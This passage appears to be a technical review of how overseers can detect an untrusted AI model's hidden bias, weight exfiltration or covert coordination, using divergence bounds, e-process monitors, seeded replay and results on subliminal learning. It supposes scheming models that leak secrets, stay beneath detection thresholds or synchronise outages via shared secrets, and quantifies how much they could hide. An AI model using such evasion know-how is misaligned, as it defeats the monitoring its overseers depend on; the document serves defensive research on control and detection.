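Suppose eight draws from the reference include each of the eight programs once, and the untrusted model picks its favourite half the time. The ratio of the untrusted model's probability to the reference's is 4 for the favourite and 4/7 for each of the other seven, so the ratios add up to 8. Dividing the favourite's ratio by this sum gives it an estimated probability of 4/8 under the untrusted model, compared with 1/8 under the reference, and both match the true probabilities.

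In the serving experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reference ran on Hugging Face's transformers library. The three alternatives ran on vLLM, a faster engine, with the weights either unchanged or compressed to 8 or 4 bits. Kulynych and Asoodeh sampled the reference's answers to 100 or 200 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks. They then passed the same answers through each alternative to get the probabilities it assigned to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answers complied.

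Only the change of engine gave narrow bounds. The bounds for the compressed versions were wide but not always overcautious, since the 4-bit version's actual rate on one benchmark came close to its lower bound. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest that wide bounds could be a sign that the model needs a fresh audit. They report no error margins for this experiment. A curve from 200 draws also has no point between zero and a probability of 1 in 200, so it gives little information about rarer events.

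The theoretical error grows in proportion to B/√n, where B is the largest possible likelihood ratio and n is the number of draws. If B is e^10, an error of one percentage point would take roughly five trillion draws. With fewer, the method can fail badly. For example, the worst model under a KL budget of 10 nats raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76% and multiplies every other probability by about 0.24. Ten thousand draws from the reference will almost certainly miss that event. Every ratio in the sample is then about 0.24, and the division in step 3 produces the same curve as for two identical models.

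An overseer can catch this by checking the average ratio before dividing. It should be close to 1, and here it is 0.24. Sampling outputs from the untrusted model would also reveal the problem immediately, because about three in four would have a log ratio of 13.5.

For long outputs, even the average ratio is hard to estimate, because ratios multiply from token to token. *A Comedy of Estimators* warns of high variance for this reason. In the 57-to-43 example, estimating the average ratio to within 10% would take about 27 billion draws from the reference, whereas twenty outputs were enough to estimate the KL divergence to within about a nat. The average ratio gives a strong guarantee but usually takes too many draws to estimate, so the overseer usually has to rely on the KL divergence, which gives a weak one.

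### Rare prompts

Even an overseer who can see every probability cannot measure the divergence on prompts they never try. Suppose an untrusted model copies the reference except when a task mentions one particular company, which happens once in 100,000 tasks. On those tasks it always writes a program that the reference would write one time in a million. The divergence on those tasks is 13.8 nats, but the average over all tasks is only 0.00014 nats. An overseer who tests 10,000 random tasks has a 90% chance of seeing none that mention the company, in which case the measured divergence is zero.

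If the test set does include such a task, the overseer should look at the largest divergence instead of the average. Rounding errors can also distort averages this small. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) studies the errors that arise when two distributions almost coincide.

Zhu and colleagues' definition of a dishonest provider allows for this kind of targeting, but they replaced answers at random in their experiments. Their detection rates therefore don't apply to a provider who replaces only the answers to chosen prompts.

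Some evidence suggests that ordinary training cannot easily confine a change to a few prompts. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on a dataset of code, their test detected the change on Wikipedia passages more than half the time after only 42 training steps. But ordinary training is not designed to limit side effects. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour would try to limit them, and so might a model that can recognise the tasks relevant to its goals.

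Doubling the number of test tasks only halves the lowest rate of misbehaviour that clean results can rule out. If a model misbehaves at a rate r, the chance that n independent tests are all clean is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This drops below 5% once rn exceeds 3, so with 95% confidence, n clean tests rule out only rates above about 3/n. If the overseer's check detects only half of the bad outputs, the limit doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model cannot tell them apart.

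An overseer who can read the model's probabilities can find the probability of any output they can write down, without waiting for the model to produce it. For example, they can feed the model a plan with a leaky database and read off its probability, even if it is one in a billion. This does not cover harmful outputs that nobody has thought of, or prompts that nobody has tried.

The overseer could also compute the likelihood ratio of every output in actual use. But on a long program, harmless differences between two separately trained models can easily add up to 100 nats, and an extra 13.8 nats would be hard to notice.

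### Whether to trust the reported probabilities

All of these estimates assume that the output was sampled from the reported P. This is reasonable if the overseer runs the untrusted model's weights on its own hardware and controls how the software picks each token. If the overseer relies on the model's own statement about its probabilities, it has no assurance that those probabilities produced the output.

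The divergence also depends on the sampling settings. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 57% and 43% but the software always picks the more likely one, the divergence from an even split is 0.69 nats per token instead of 0.01. Models that reason before answering are also harder to measure, because the probabilities such a model assigns to its answer depend on the reasoning it has just written, whereas P averages over all the reasoning it might have written.

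If someone else controls the server, recomputing the probabilities with a trusted copy of the model is not enough. Rinberg and colleagues point out that some verification methods compare a model's internal activations, which shows only that the text is consistent with the model. An attacker can choose any text, run it through the real model and submit genuine activations.

The remedy uses the fact that sampling software picks each token by combining the next-token distribution with a pseudorandom number. A verifier who knows the starting seed can therefore repeat the calculation and check every token. Honest runs sometimes disagree because machines round differently, so the verifier estimates how likely each token is given such errors. Checking a finished text is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, since the model can process all the tokens in parallel. On Qwen3-30B-A3B,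 an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information that an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server would allow, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

*DiFR* (2025) contrasts this kind of check with two-sample and rank tests, which show only that outputs are statistically consistent with the reference. A successful replay shows that a particular output was an ordinary draw from P, so the overseer can rely on its likelihood ratio. It is not evidence that P is harmless, because every replay will also match if the untrusted model's own weights make it favour the leaky database. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which leaking the weights is the model's intended behaviour.

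## Detecting a small bias over many outputs

One output gives little evidence of a slight preference, but the evidence from many outputs adds up. Suppose the reference picks MongoDB in half of its plans and PostgreSQL in the rest, while the untrusted model picks MongoDB in 57%. Each MongoDB plan multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.57/0.50, or 1.14, and each PostgreSQL plan multiplies it by 0.43/0.50, or 0.86. If the plans come from the untrusted model, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by the KL divergence per plan, which is about 0.01 nats here. An overseer who starts with even odds therefore needs about 460 plans to reach odds of 100 to 1, since ln 100 is about 4.6 nats.

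The figure of 460 plans is an average. After that many plans, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, and in roughly one case in fifteen the evidence still favours the reference. The overseer needs about 1,300 plans to be 95% sure of reaching 100 to 1. Smaller biases take far more plans to detect. If the untrusted model picks MongoDB in 51% of plans, the divergence is 0.0002 nats per plan and the average rises to 23,000 plans.

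### When the form of the bias is unknown

The calculation assumes that the overseer knows to count databases and knows the figure of 57%. An overseer who knows to count databases but doesn't know the rate can estimate it from earlier plans and use the estimate to score the next one. With a standard method, this lowers the total score by at most about half the logarithm of the number of plans, plus 0.7 nats. The average number of plans needed to detect the bias then rises from about 460 to about 900.

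An overseer who does not know which feature to count can compute a separate likelihood ratio for each of K suspected biases and average them. As Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), the average is never less than 1/K of the largest ratio, so the overseer loses at most ln K nats of evidence by averaging. For a list of 1,000 biases, that is at most 6.9 nats. If each plan provides 0.01 nats, making up the loss takes up to about 700 additional plans, or about 1,400 for a list of a million.

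But the list has to contain the right bias. A model that favours MongoDB for banks and PostgreSQL for hospitals could leave the overall split at 50–50, and an overseer who counted only databases would miss the bias. A list of every possible pattern would be far too long. There are nearly 2^1,000,000 ways to choose half of a million programs, and the logarithm of that number is about 690,000 nats. An overseer who reads the untrusted model's probabilities, as discussed earlier, does not need to search for the bias.

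### What no test can detect

Any alarm, however clever, goes off on some set of outputs. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under P, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of the same set under Q. The two can differ by at most the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits in turn. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses this argument to bound the detection of AI agents that secretly coordinate:

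detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D/2)

Here D is the total divergence over everything the overseer examines. Ten plans from the 57% model have a total divergence of 0.1 nats. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Ghanem's formula then limits the detection rate to at most 23%. The two-group inequality used earlier for rare events gives a stricter limit of 8%, which rises to 36% with a hundred plans, or 1 nat. No test can reliably tell the two models apart while the total divergence stays well below 1 nat.

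In Ghanem's example, an adversary can keep the detection rate within five percentage points of the false-alarm rate by limiting divergence to 0.005 nats per decision. This protects the adversary only if the overseer judges each decision separately. Over 1,000 decisions the same divergence adds up to 5 nats, which is enough for odds of about 150 to 1.

If the outputs are independent, an overseer who sees only a fraction of them collects only that fraction of the divergence, so checking one plan in ten means waiting ten times as long. Ghanem argues that this estimate overstates the overseer's information when outputs are positively correlated, but it can also understate it. For example, if two outputs are always identical, seeing one is as informative as seeing both.

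### The square-root law

How many choices can a patient model influence before anyone could notice? Suppose it handles n tasks on which the reference is evenly split between two databases. It copies the reference, except that on about m tasks, chosen at random, it always picks MongoDB. It would have picked MongoDB on half of those anyway, so its overall rate is ½ + δ, where δ = m/(2n). The divergence per task is

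(½ + δ) ln(1 + 2δ) + (½ − δ) ln(1 − 2δ) ≈ 2δ²

The terms proportional to δ cancel, leaving only the δ² term. Over n tasks the total is 2nδ², or m²/(2n). To keep the total at or below 0.1 nats, the model can override at most m = √(0.2n) choices, which is about 45 in 10,000 tasks and 447 in a million. A hundredfold increase in tasks allows only ten times as many overrides, so the share of tasks the model can safely influence falls from 0.45% to 0.045%.

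The limit is much lower for outputs that the reference rarely produces. If the reference makes a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks contain about 100 such mistakes, and the model can add only four or five more while staying within 0.1 nats. If the reference instead chooses MongoDB in half of the tasks, the model can add more than 200 MongoDB plans within the same limit. A cautious adversary would therefore do better to exploit common choices than to cause rare mistakes.

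The model also relies on the overseer not knowing which tasks the model overrode. If the overseer could identify those tasks, each would contribute ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence, and ten would give odds of about 1,000 to 1.

The same law is well known in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking objects such as photographs. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender whose images differ statistically from ordinary ones must keep the hidden payload proportional to the square root of the number of images to avoid almost certain detection. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) states that quadrupling the cover material only doubles the amount of data that can be hidden at the same risk of detection. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the law to the mathematics of hypothesis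 testing, which the derivation above also uses.

Researchers disagree about how general the law is. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* describes it as valid for any hiding method, but *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) says such results deserve "a pinch of salt", because some models of the problem let the hidden payload grow in proportion to the cover. Whether the law applies depends on whether the sender can match the innocent distribution. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that a sender who keeps learning the distribution from more cover material can avoid the law's limit, while for one who cannot, the rate per symbol must fall to zero. The limit also would not apply to an untrusted model that could serve its own ends while matching the reference exactly.

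Even where the law holds, it limits only how often the model acts. The number of overrides that can go unnoticed keeps growing as outputs accumulate, and leaking a single password may be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

An overseer of a deployed model would like to check the evidence after every output and stop the model as soon as it is strong enough. Ordinary tests do not allow this because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If each of 14 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is above 50%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

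An *e-process* solves this problem with a running score:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. Before each output, decide how to score it, using only what happened earlier.
3. After the output, multiply the score by a factor whose average under the reference is at most 1.
4. Raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, however long the monitoring runs. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also applies to a gambler in a casino where no bet is profitable on average. If he arrives with $1 and leaves on reaching $100, he takes home at most $1 on average, so his chance of reaching $100 is at most 1%. The outputs don't need to be independent, as long as each factor averages at most 1 given everything that came before.

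The likelihood ratio in the database example is an e-process, since its factors of 1.14 and 0.86 average exactly 1 when the reference is evenly split. An overseer who raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 100 will wrongly accuse the reference at most 1% of the time, even after a million plans. Because the e-process lets the overseer stop at any time, it needs more plans than a test with the same false-alarm rate and a sample size fixed in advance. To catch the 57% model half the time, the e-process needs about 400 plans and the fixed-size test about 280.

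### Replaying a server's choices

Researchers have applied these ideas most successfully to the compromised server described earlier, where the overseer replays the sampling with the same random seed. The replay changes the reference distribution, which makes deviations far easier to see.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In one common sampling method, the software uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, adds it to that token's score and outputs the token with the highest total. Once the seed is fixed, only one token is correct at each position, except where rounding errors could swap two tokens with nearly equal totals. *DiFR* reports that more than 98% of tokens match on replay, and that the rest usually have only two or three alternatives.

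Knowing the seed can turn an ordinary-looking token into strong evidence. Without the seed, if a server always picks the same one of two equally likely tokens, each choice has a likelihood ratio of 2. With the seed, an honest server might output a different token only once in 1,000 times when the seed clearly favors one. A deliberate departure then has a likelihood ratio of up to 1,000, which gives about ten times as many nats of evidence.

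Suppose a server tampers with 1% of its replies. If replaying a reply with its seed always exposes tampering, checking 460 random replies gives a 99% chance of finding at least one tampered reply, as Rinberg and colleagues calculate. Without the seed, if tampering only forces an evenly split choice one way, the divergence is 0.00005 nats per reply, so the overseer would need about 92,000 replies to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of tampering.

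*DiFR* scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total, then averages the scores over many tokens. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, it detected 4-bit compression or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Averaging is necessary because even a slightly altered model often produces the same token more than 95% of the time, and a matching token doesn't reveal the change.

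The test also still worked when a provider adjusted the randomness of a compressed model until its average surprisal matched the original's. A surprisal test did only slightly better than chance after that adjustment.

*DiFR* missed some small deviations on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when honest servers could use different chips. These included a slight increase in randomness and a bug that chose between the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both.

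### How much a compromised server can hide

Rinberg and colleagues wanted a limit on leakage that holds whatever the attacker does. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. Their classifier labels a token safe if rounding errors could plausibly explain it. It labels any other token suspicious if the model ranked it near the top, and dangerous otherwise. Counting the tokens the classifier would accept at each position gives an upper limit on how much information could leak. The 0.5% figure given earlier for Qwen3-30B-A3B is this limit, and it means stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long.

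The false-alarm rate of below 1% mentioned earlier is a loose upper bound, because the paper's abstract puts the rate below 0.01%. This rate is per token, not per reply. At 1% per token, about 99% of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm, compared with about 5% at 0.01%. Even the lower rate is too high for an alarm that goes off at the first token classified as dangerous, because 70,000 honest tokens would produce about seven false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so they report no detection times.

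Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues supply that missing step with an e-process that updates once per reply. For each reply, the monitor checks whether the server departed from the correct token at any point where that token led by more than a certain margin. The margin matters because rounding errors often cause mismatches in honest replies. Between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, but few mismatches came at wide margins. The monitor runs seven e-processes with different margins and averages their scores, so nobody has to guess which margin will be most revealing.

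The monitor first sets an upper limit on how often honest replies trigger each event, using 125 replies made while the server is known to be honest. Suppose that limit is 10% for some margin, and recent replies have triggered the event 20% of the time. The next reply doubles the score if it triggers the event and lowers it by 11% if it doesn't. These factors average 1 if the true rate is 10%. The monitor raises the alarm at a score of 200, which allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. Another 0.5% covers the chance that calibration set the limit too low.

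Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 250 replies per setting, of up to 512 tokens each, and resampled them to form 1,000 streams of 250 replies. One attacker did not know the seed and sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits of hidden data per token, and the monitor caught it in every stream. A stronger attacker knew the seed and could confine its departures to near-ties. They tested this attacker at three rates. The table shows the median number of replies before the alarm for the first attacker, and the share of streams in which the monitor caught the second within 250 replies.

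| Model | Seed unknown: replies to alarm | Seed known: lowest rate | Seed known: middle rate | Seed known: highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007 bits | 46% at 0.018 bits | 100% at 0.036 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010 bits | 100% at 0.026 bits | 100% at 0.047 bits |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010 bits | 0% at 0.024 bits | 2% at 0.046 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007 bits | 0% at 0.017 bits | 0% at 0.030 bits |

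On Qwen3-32B, the monitor took a median of 204 replies to raise an alarm against the stronger attacker at the lowest rate, 85 at the middle rate and 30 at the highest. It did badly on the last two models because their honest replies also contained more mismatches at wide margins. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Small rounding errors may cause the mismatches by changing which parts a token uses, but four models are too few to establish this.

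The monitor raised no false alarms in any honest stream. The 1,000 streams per model are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be, because all the streams for a model reuse the same 250 honest replies. In their original order, the honest replies reached a highest score of about 1.2, far below 200. An alarm set to go off at the first token that the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues labels dangerous went off in at least 98% of honest streams and never caught the attacker without the seed. This comparison is a little unfair because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed using the classifier this way.

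The rates that escaped detection are low but can still do harm. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Sending the model's own weights at that rate, with 16 bits per parameter, would take about 16 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that such rates could adequately slow the theft of weights but do not protect small secrets.

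Checking more replies would not necessarily expose these attacks, because calibration also limits what the monitor can detect. If none of the 125 honest replies triggers an event, the overseer can conclude only that the honest rate is below about 5.6%. An attacker who stays below the calibrated limit at all seven margins has at most a 0.5% chance of ever causing an alarm. The number of undetected departures can then grow in proportion to the number of replies, much faster than the square-root law would allow. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 7,200 honest replies with no events. The false-alarm guarantee also lapses if the prompts or the serving software change after calibration, so the overseer would have to recalibrate.

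### Why a weaker reference does not work as well

Replay works because the server and the overseer run the same model, so an honest server's outputs should almost never differ from the overseer's. But a strong model's outputs can differ from a weak one's for many innocent reasons. At 0.1 nats per token, a modest gap between separately trained models, an e-process that tests a strong model against a weak reference would reach odds of 100 to 1 and set off the alarm after about 46 tokens, whether the strong model was innocent or malicious.

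Collecting more outputs does not help the overseer identify the cause of a bias. Suppose a strong model picks MongoDB in 60% of plans. After 10,000 plans, the overseer has about 200 nats of evidence that the rate is not 50%, but no evidence about whether the cause is training data, better judgement or a plan to leak files. Random variation averages out over many outputs, but innocent preferences accumulate in the same way as malicious ones.

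The overseer could instead test whether the model departs from how an innocent strong model would behave. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues were able to calibrate their monitor on a period when the server was known to be honest. But nobody has a strong model known to be innocent, and an overseer who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. Without one, the overseer could accept a wider range of behaviour, such as any MongoDB rate up to 65%. A malicious model could then add 1,500 MongoDB plans in 10,000 tasks with almost no risk of detection, whereas a 50% reference would allow it only about 22 before the total divergence reached 0.1 nats.

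Sharing a seed between the two models does not solve the problem either, because the same random numbers lead to different tokens wherever the models' scores differ. Replaying the untrusted model against its own weights avoids those mismatches, but a match shows only that the tokens were sampled correctly from those weights. The e-process would accumulate no evidence of a preference in the weights themselves.

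Comparing the untrusted model with itself is a more promising use of accumulated evidence. Ghanem's proposed detector for colluding agents includes a test that shuffles the agents' identities, since outcomes among honest agents should not depend on which agent is which. The detector has no measured results yet. An overseer could adapt this test by giving the untrusted model many tasks with the client's name assigned at random, then checking whether its choice of database depends on the name. Skill and style affect every client's plans alike, so even a slight dependence would become detectable over enough tasks, but the test would miss a model that picks the leaky database for every client.

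## Selection that the output distribution does not show

A model that picks MongoDB for every bank and PostgreSQL for every hospital can match a reference that picks each database half the time, as long as half of its clients are banks. An overseer who sorts the plans by type of client will soon notice the pattern. But the choice may depend on something the overseer doesn't have and so can't sort by, such as a key that the model shares with another system. The model can then choose every output deliberately while its outputs as a whole have the same distribution as the reference's.

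### Selection given a secret

Call the secret S, and write P_s for the model's output distribution when the secret has the value s. An observer who doesn't know the secret sees the average of these distributions over all its possible values, which is P. The likelihood ratio of an output, given the secret, is a product of two factors:

P_s(y)/Q(y) = [P_s(y)/P(y)] × [P(y)/Q(y)]

Now take logarithms and average, over the outputs for each secret and then over the secrets. The second factor doesn't depend on the secret, and outputs from all secrets together follow P, so its average logarithm is KL(P‖Q). The result is

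average of KL(P_S‖Q) = I(S;Y) + KL(P‖Q)

The *mutual information* I(S;Y) between the secret S and the output Y is the average of KL(P_S‖P), and it measures how much the output reveals about the secret. The model's total selection, the average of KL(P_S‖Q), equals I(S;Y) + KL(P‖Q). I(S;Y) is the part hidden from an observer without the secret, and KL(P‖Q) is the visible part. This identity is a standard result, which Yang, Collins and colleagues (2017) call the golden formula in *Beta-Beta Bounds*.

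In the eight-program task, suppose the secret is three random bits and each of its eight values picks out a different program. Someone who knows the secret can predict the program, so the total selection is 3 bits. To everyone else, each program appears with probability 1/8, as under the reference, so the visible divergence is zero and all 3 bits are hidden.

The secret hides all of the selection only if the model uses a new one for each task. If the model uses the same three bits for ten tasks of this kind, it returns the same program ten times. The total selection is then 30 bits, but a three-bit secret can hide at most 3 of them, so at least 27 are visible. In general, the visible divergence is at least the total selection minus the length of the secret in bits.

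If the visible divergence is zero, the hidden part of the selection also cannot exceed the entropy of the reference. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives this result for hidden messages. The limit is 3 bits for eight equally likely programs and about 2,800 bits for 1,000 tokens of general text, at the 142 bits per 50 tokens estimated earlier.

### Secure hidden communication

Steganography usually involves a sender and a receiver who share a key, and a watcher who reads all their messages and knows what innocent traffic looks like. Cachin defined security for this setting in 1998, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates his definition. A method is ε-secure if the KL divergence between innocent traffic and traffic with hidden content is less than ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

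Cachin's divergence puts innocent traffic first, so in the notation used here it is KL(Q‖P), the reverse of the KL(P‖Q) that a KL budget limits. If either divergence is zero, so is the other, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose a model copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes something the reference never would. KL(Q‖P) is then about 0.01 nats, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Hidden communication can therefore be nearly secure by Cachin's standard and still exceed any KL budget.

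*Perfectly Secure Steganography* describes a weaker standard that Cachin also proposed for long sequences. It requires only that the divergence per symbol tend to zero as the sequence grows. A method could meet this standard with a total divergence of √n nats over n symbols. Over 10,000 symbols, the divergence would be only 0.01 nats per symbol, but the total would be 100 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for anyone who knows the distribution of the hidden traffic.

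Perfect security in the strict sense is achievable. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* shows that a scheme achieves it exactly when the hidden content and the output have a joint distribution in which the output alone still follows the innocent distribution. The eight-program example meets this condition.

Perfect security over many outputs takes a long key, but hidden communication with a short key can still be secure against any observer with realistic computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, prove that this is possible if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples from the innocent distribution. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The observer in their definition knows the method and the innocent distribution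 and may choose the messages to hide, but does not have the key. They also prove that both conditions are necessary, so an untrusted model that cannot imitate the reference has no such guarantee of staying hidden.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) reaches a similar result for watermarks, again assuming one-way functions. Someone with the key can recognise the marked text, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if the tester chooses the prompts. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) still uses this standard. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, points out that such a watermark can't change any efficiently computable measure of quality, because the change would reveal the watermark. The same reasoning applies to any estimate of divergence computed efficiently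 from sampled text.

The divergence can still be large in these cases. Suppose a 128-bit key guides 1,000 outputs, with 3 bits of selection in each. The identity implies that at least 2,872 of the 3,000 bits are visible in principle. Christ and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited time can detect this kind of watermark from a moderate number of samples by trying every possible key. But a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

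A model can hide a watermark only if the prompt allows more than one response. Christ and colleagues prove that watermarks on outputs with t bits of surprisal can be detected with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. On the eight-program task, t is only 3, so an overseer can easily detect a model with a fixed key by repeating the task a few times and seeing that it returns the same program.

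According to Rinberg and colleagues, a message hidden in a language model's response can contain nearly as many bits as the response has entropy, whereas watermarks built to survive editing carry only about one bit per 128 bits of entropy. In 1,000 tokens of general text, that is roughly 2,800 bits for a hidden message and 22 for a watermark.

### What zero divergence guarantees

If KL(P‖Q) is zero, every event that depends only on the output is equally likely under P and Q. If the reference leaks a password in one program in a million, so does the untrusted model. The same is true of later events, such as damage when a customer runs the program, provided that nothing that responds to the output has information about the secret.

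The divergence covers only the outputs that the overseer compares together. The model that reused its three-bit secret across a series of programs had zero divergence on each program separately but 27 bits over the whole series.

The guarantee does not cover events that depend on both the output and the secret. Suppose two copies of an untrusted model maintain a main server and its backup, and each copy picks one of eight nightly slots to take its server offline. The reference picks slots evenly and independently, so under the reference the servers would both be down at the same time on one night in eight. If the copies share a fresh secret every night, they can use it to pick the same slot every time, while each copy's own choices still match the reference distribution exactly.

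An overseer will find a divergence of 3 bits per night by comparing pairs of choices with pairs from the reference, but none by looking only at the main server's schedule, however long the record. Comparing the outputs of several systems jointly is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't help when the other system belongs to someone else or acts out of sight.

The earlier bounds apply to such events if D stands for the total selection, including the hidden part. Twenty hidden bits are enough to guarantee a match that would otherwise happen about once in a million times. The overseer can't measure those bits without the secret, but can limit them by leaving the model less choice. For example, putting programs into a standard form that leaves only eight valid ones limits the hidden part to 3 bits per program. Combining the probabilities of several models, as Kalai proposes, can also limit how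 much a response leaks, even if no one detects the leak.

### Subliminal learning

A receiver can be a partner that knows a key, or a new model that a developer trains on the untrusted model's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows an earlier procedure. The researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any completion that refers to the trait, then train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining completions. The student is never given the instruction, but it tends to name cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. According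 to the paper, the instruction works much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found the effect in a small Pythia model after training all of its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

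Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and the student need to have in common. They trained thousands of students with varying settings and compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students exceeded every control and, among those, the median rise in that probability.

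| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights clearly help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model. But shared starting weights are not necessary. In the last row, 5,010 students exceeded every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. In OLMo, another model family, sharing the starting weights mattered less. Students with different starting weights but the same training text did slightly better than those with the same starting weights but different text.

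Two other studies suggest the effect is harder to contain than the original experiment implies. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up traits similar to the teacher's, so an overseer who tests only for the teacher's own trait could miss a change. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly over the generations.

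In all of these cases, the teacher's numbers follow a different distribution from the original model's, because the teacher has an instruction that the original lacks. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's completions, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's completions with a random draw at those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. An overseer with enough unbiased completions could find the difference in frequencies by counting. Earlier tests of this kind on chat models removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models probably lies in subtler patterns. These can also be detected in principle, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovers the teacher's trait from the training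 data.

If the completions as a whole had exactly the original model's distribution, a student trained on them would be no more likely to acquire the trait than a control, because what a student learns depends on the data and on chance events in training unrelated to the teacher's trait. Shared starting weights can make the student more sensitive to a faint signal in the data, but they can't transmit the trait without one.

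Very small divergences could be enough to change the result of training. If each of 10,000 completions diverged by only 0.001 nats, the total would be 10 nats, which by the earlier bound could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million training result to as much as 76%. An overseer who wants to limit what a new model can learn from an untrusted one therefore has to limit the total divergence across the whole dataset.

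The comparison must also include everything the student receives. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities for it. The preference still transferred, although a check of the text would have found nothing because the teacher wrote none of it.

### Randomness from the overseer

The secret in the eight-program task takes the place of a random draw, so the overseer could try to prevent the problem by making the draw itself. The model states a probability for each program, and the overseer's random number picks the output. If the model gives every program a probability of 1/8, the secret has no influence. The model can still use the secret to select a program by giving it a probability of 100%, but a comparison with the reference then shows all 3 bits of selection.

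For this to work, the overseer has to know everything that affects the probabilities, including the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, and any memory or earlier reasoning. It also has to confirm that the output follows from those probabilities and its own random numbers. Fixed-seed replay is a practical version of this check, though rounding errors still allow some hidden choices.

The model must also commit to its probabilities before it has access to the random numbers. Suppose the overseer draws the number 5 and takes the fifth program on the model's list. If the model had access to that number in advance, it could choose which program to put fifth while its stated probabilities stayed equal. Drawing at random from a few finished outputs the model proposed is an even weaker safeguard, because all of them might use MongoDB.

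Even when all these conditions hold, the overseer needs a close reference, because 3 bits are easy to miss among the innocent differences between separately trained models. A model whose secret affects its probabilities would put unusually high probability on particular options when the choice is arbitrary, but ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same effect.

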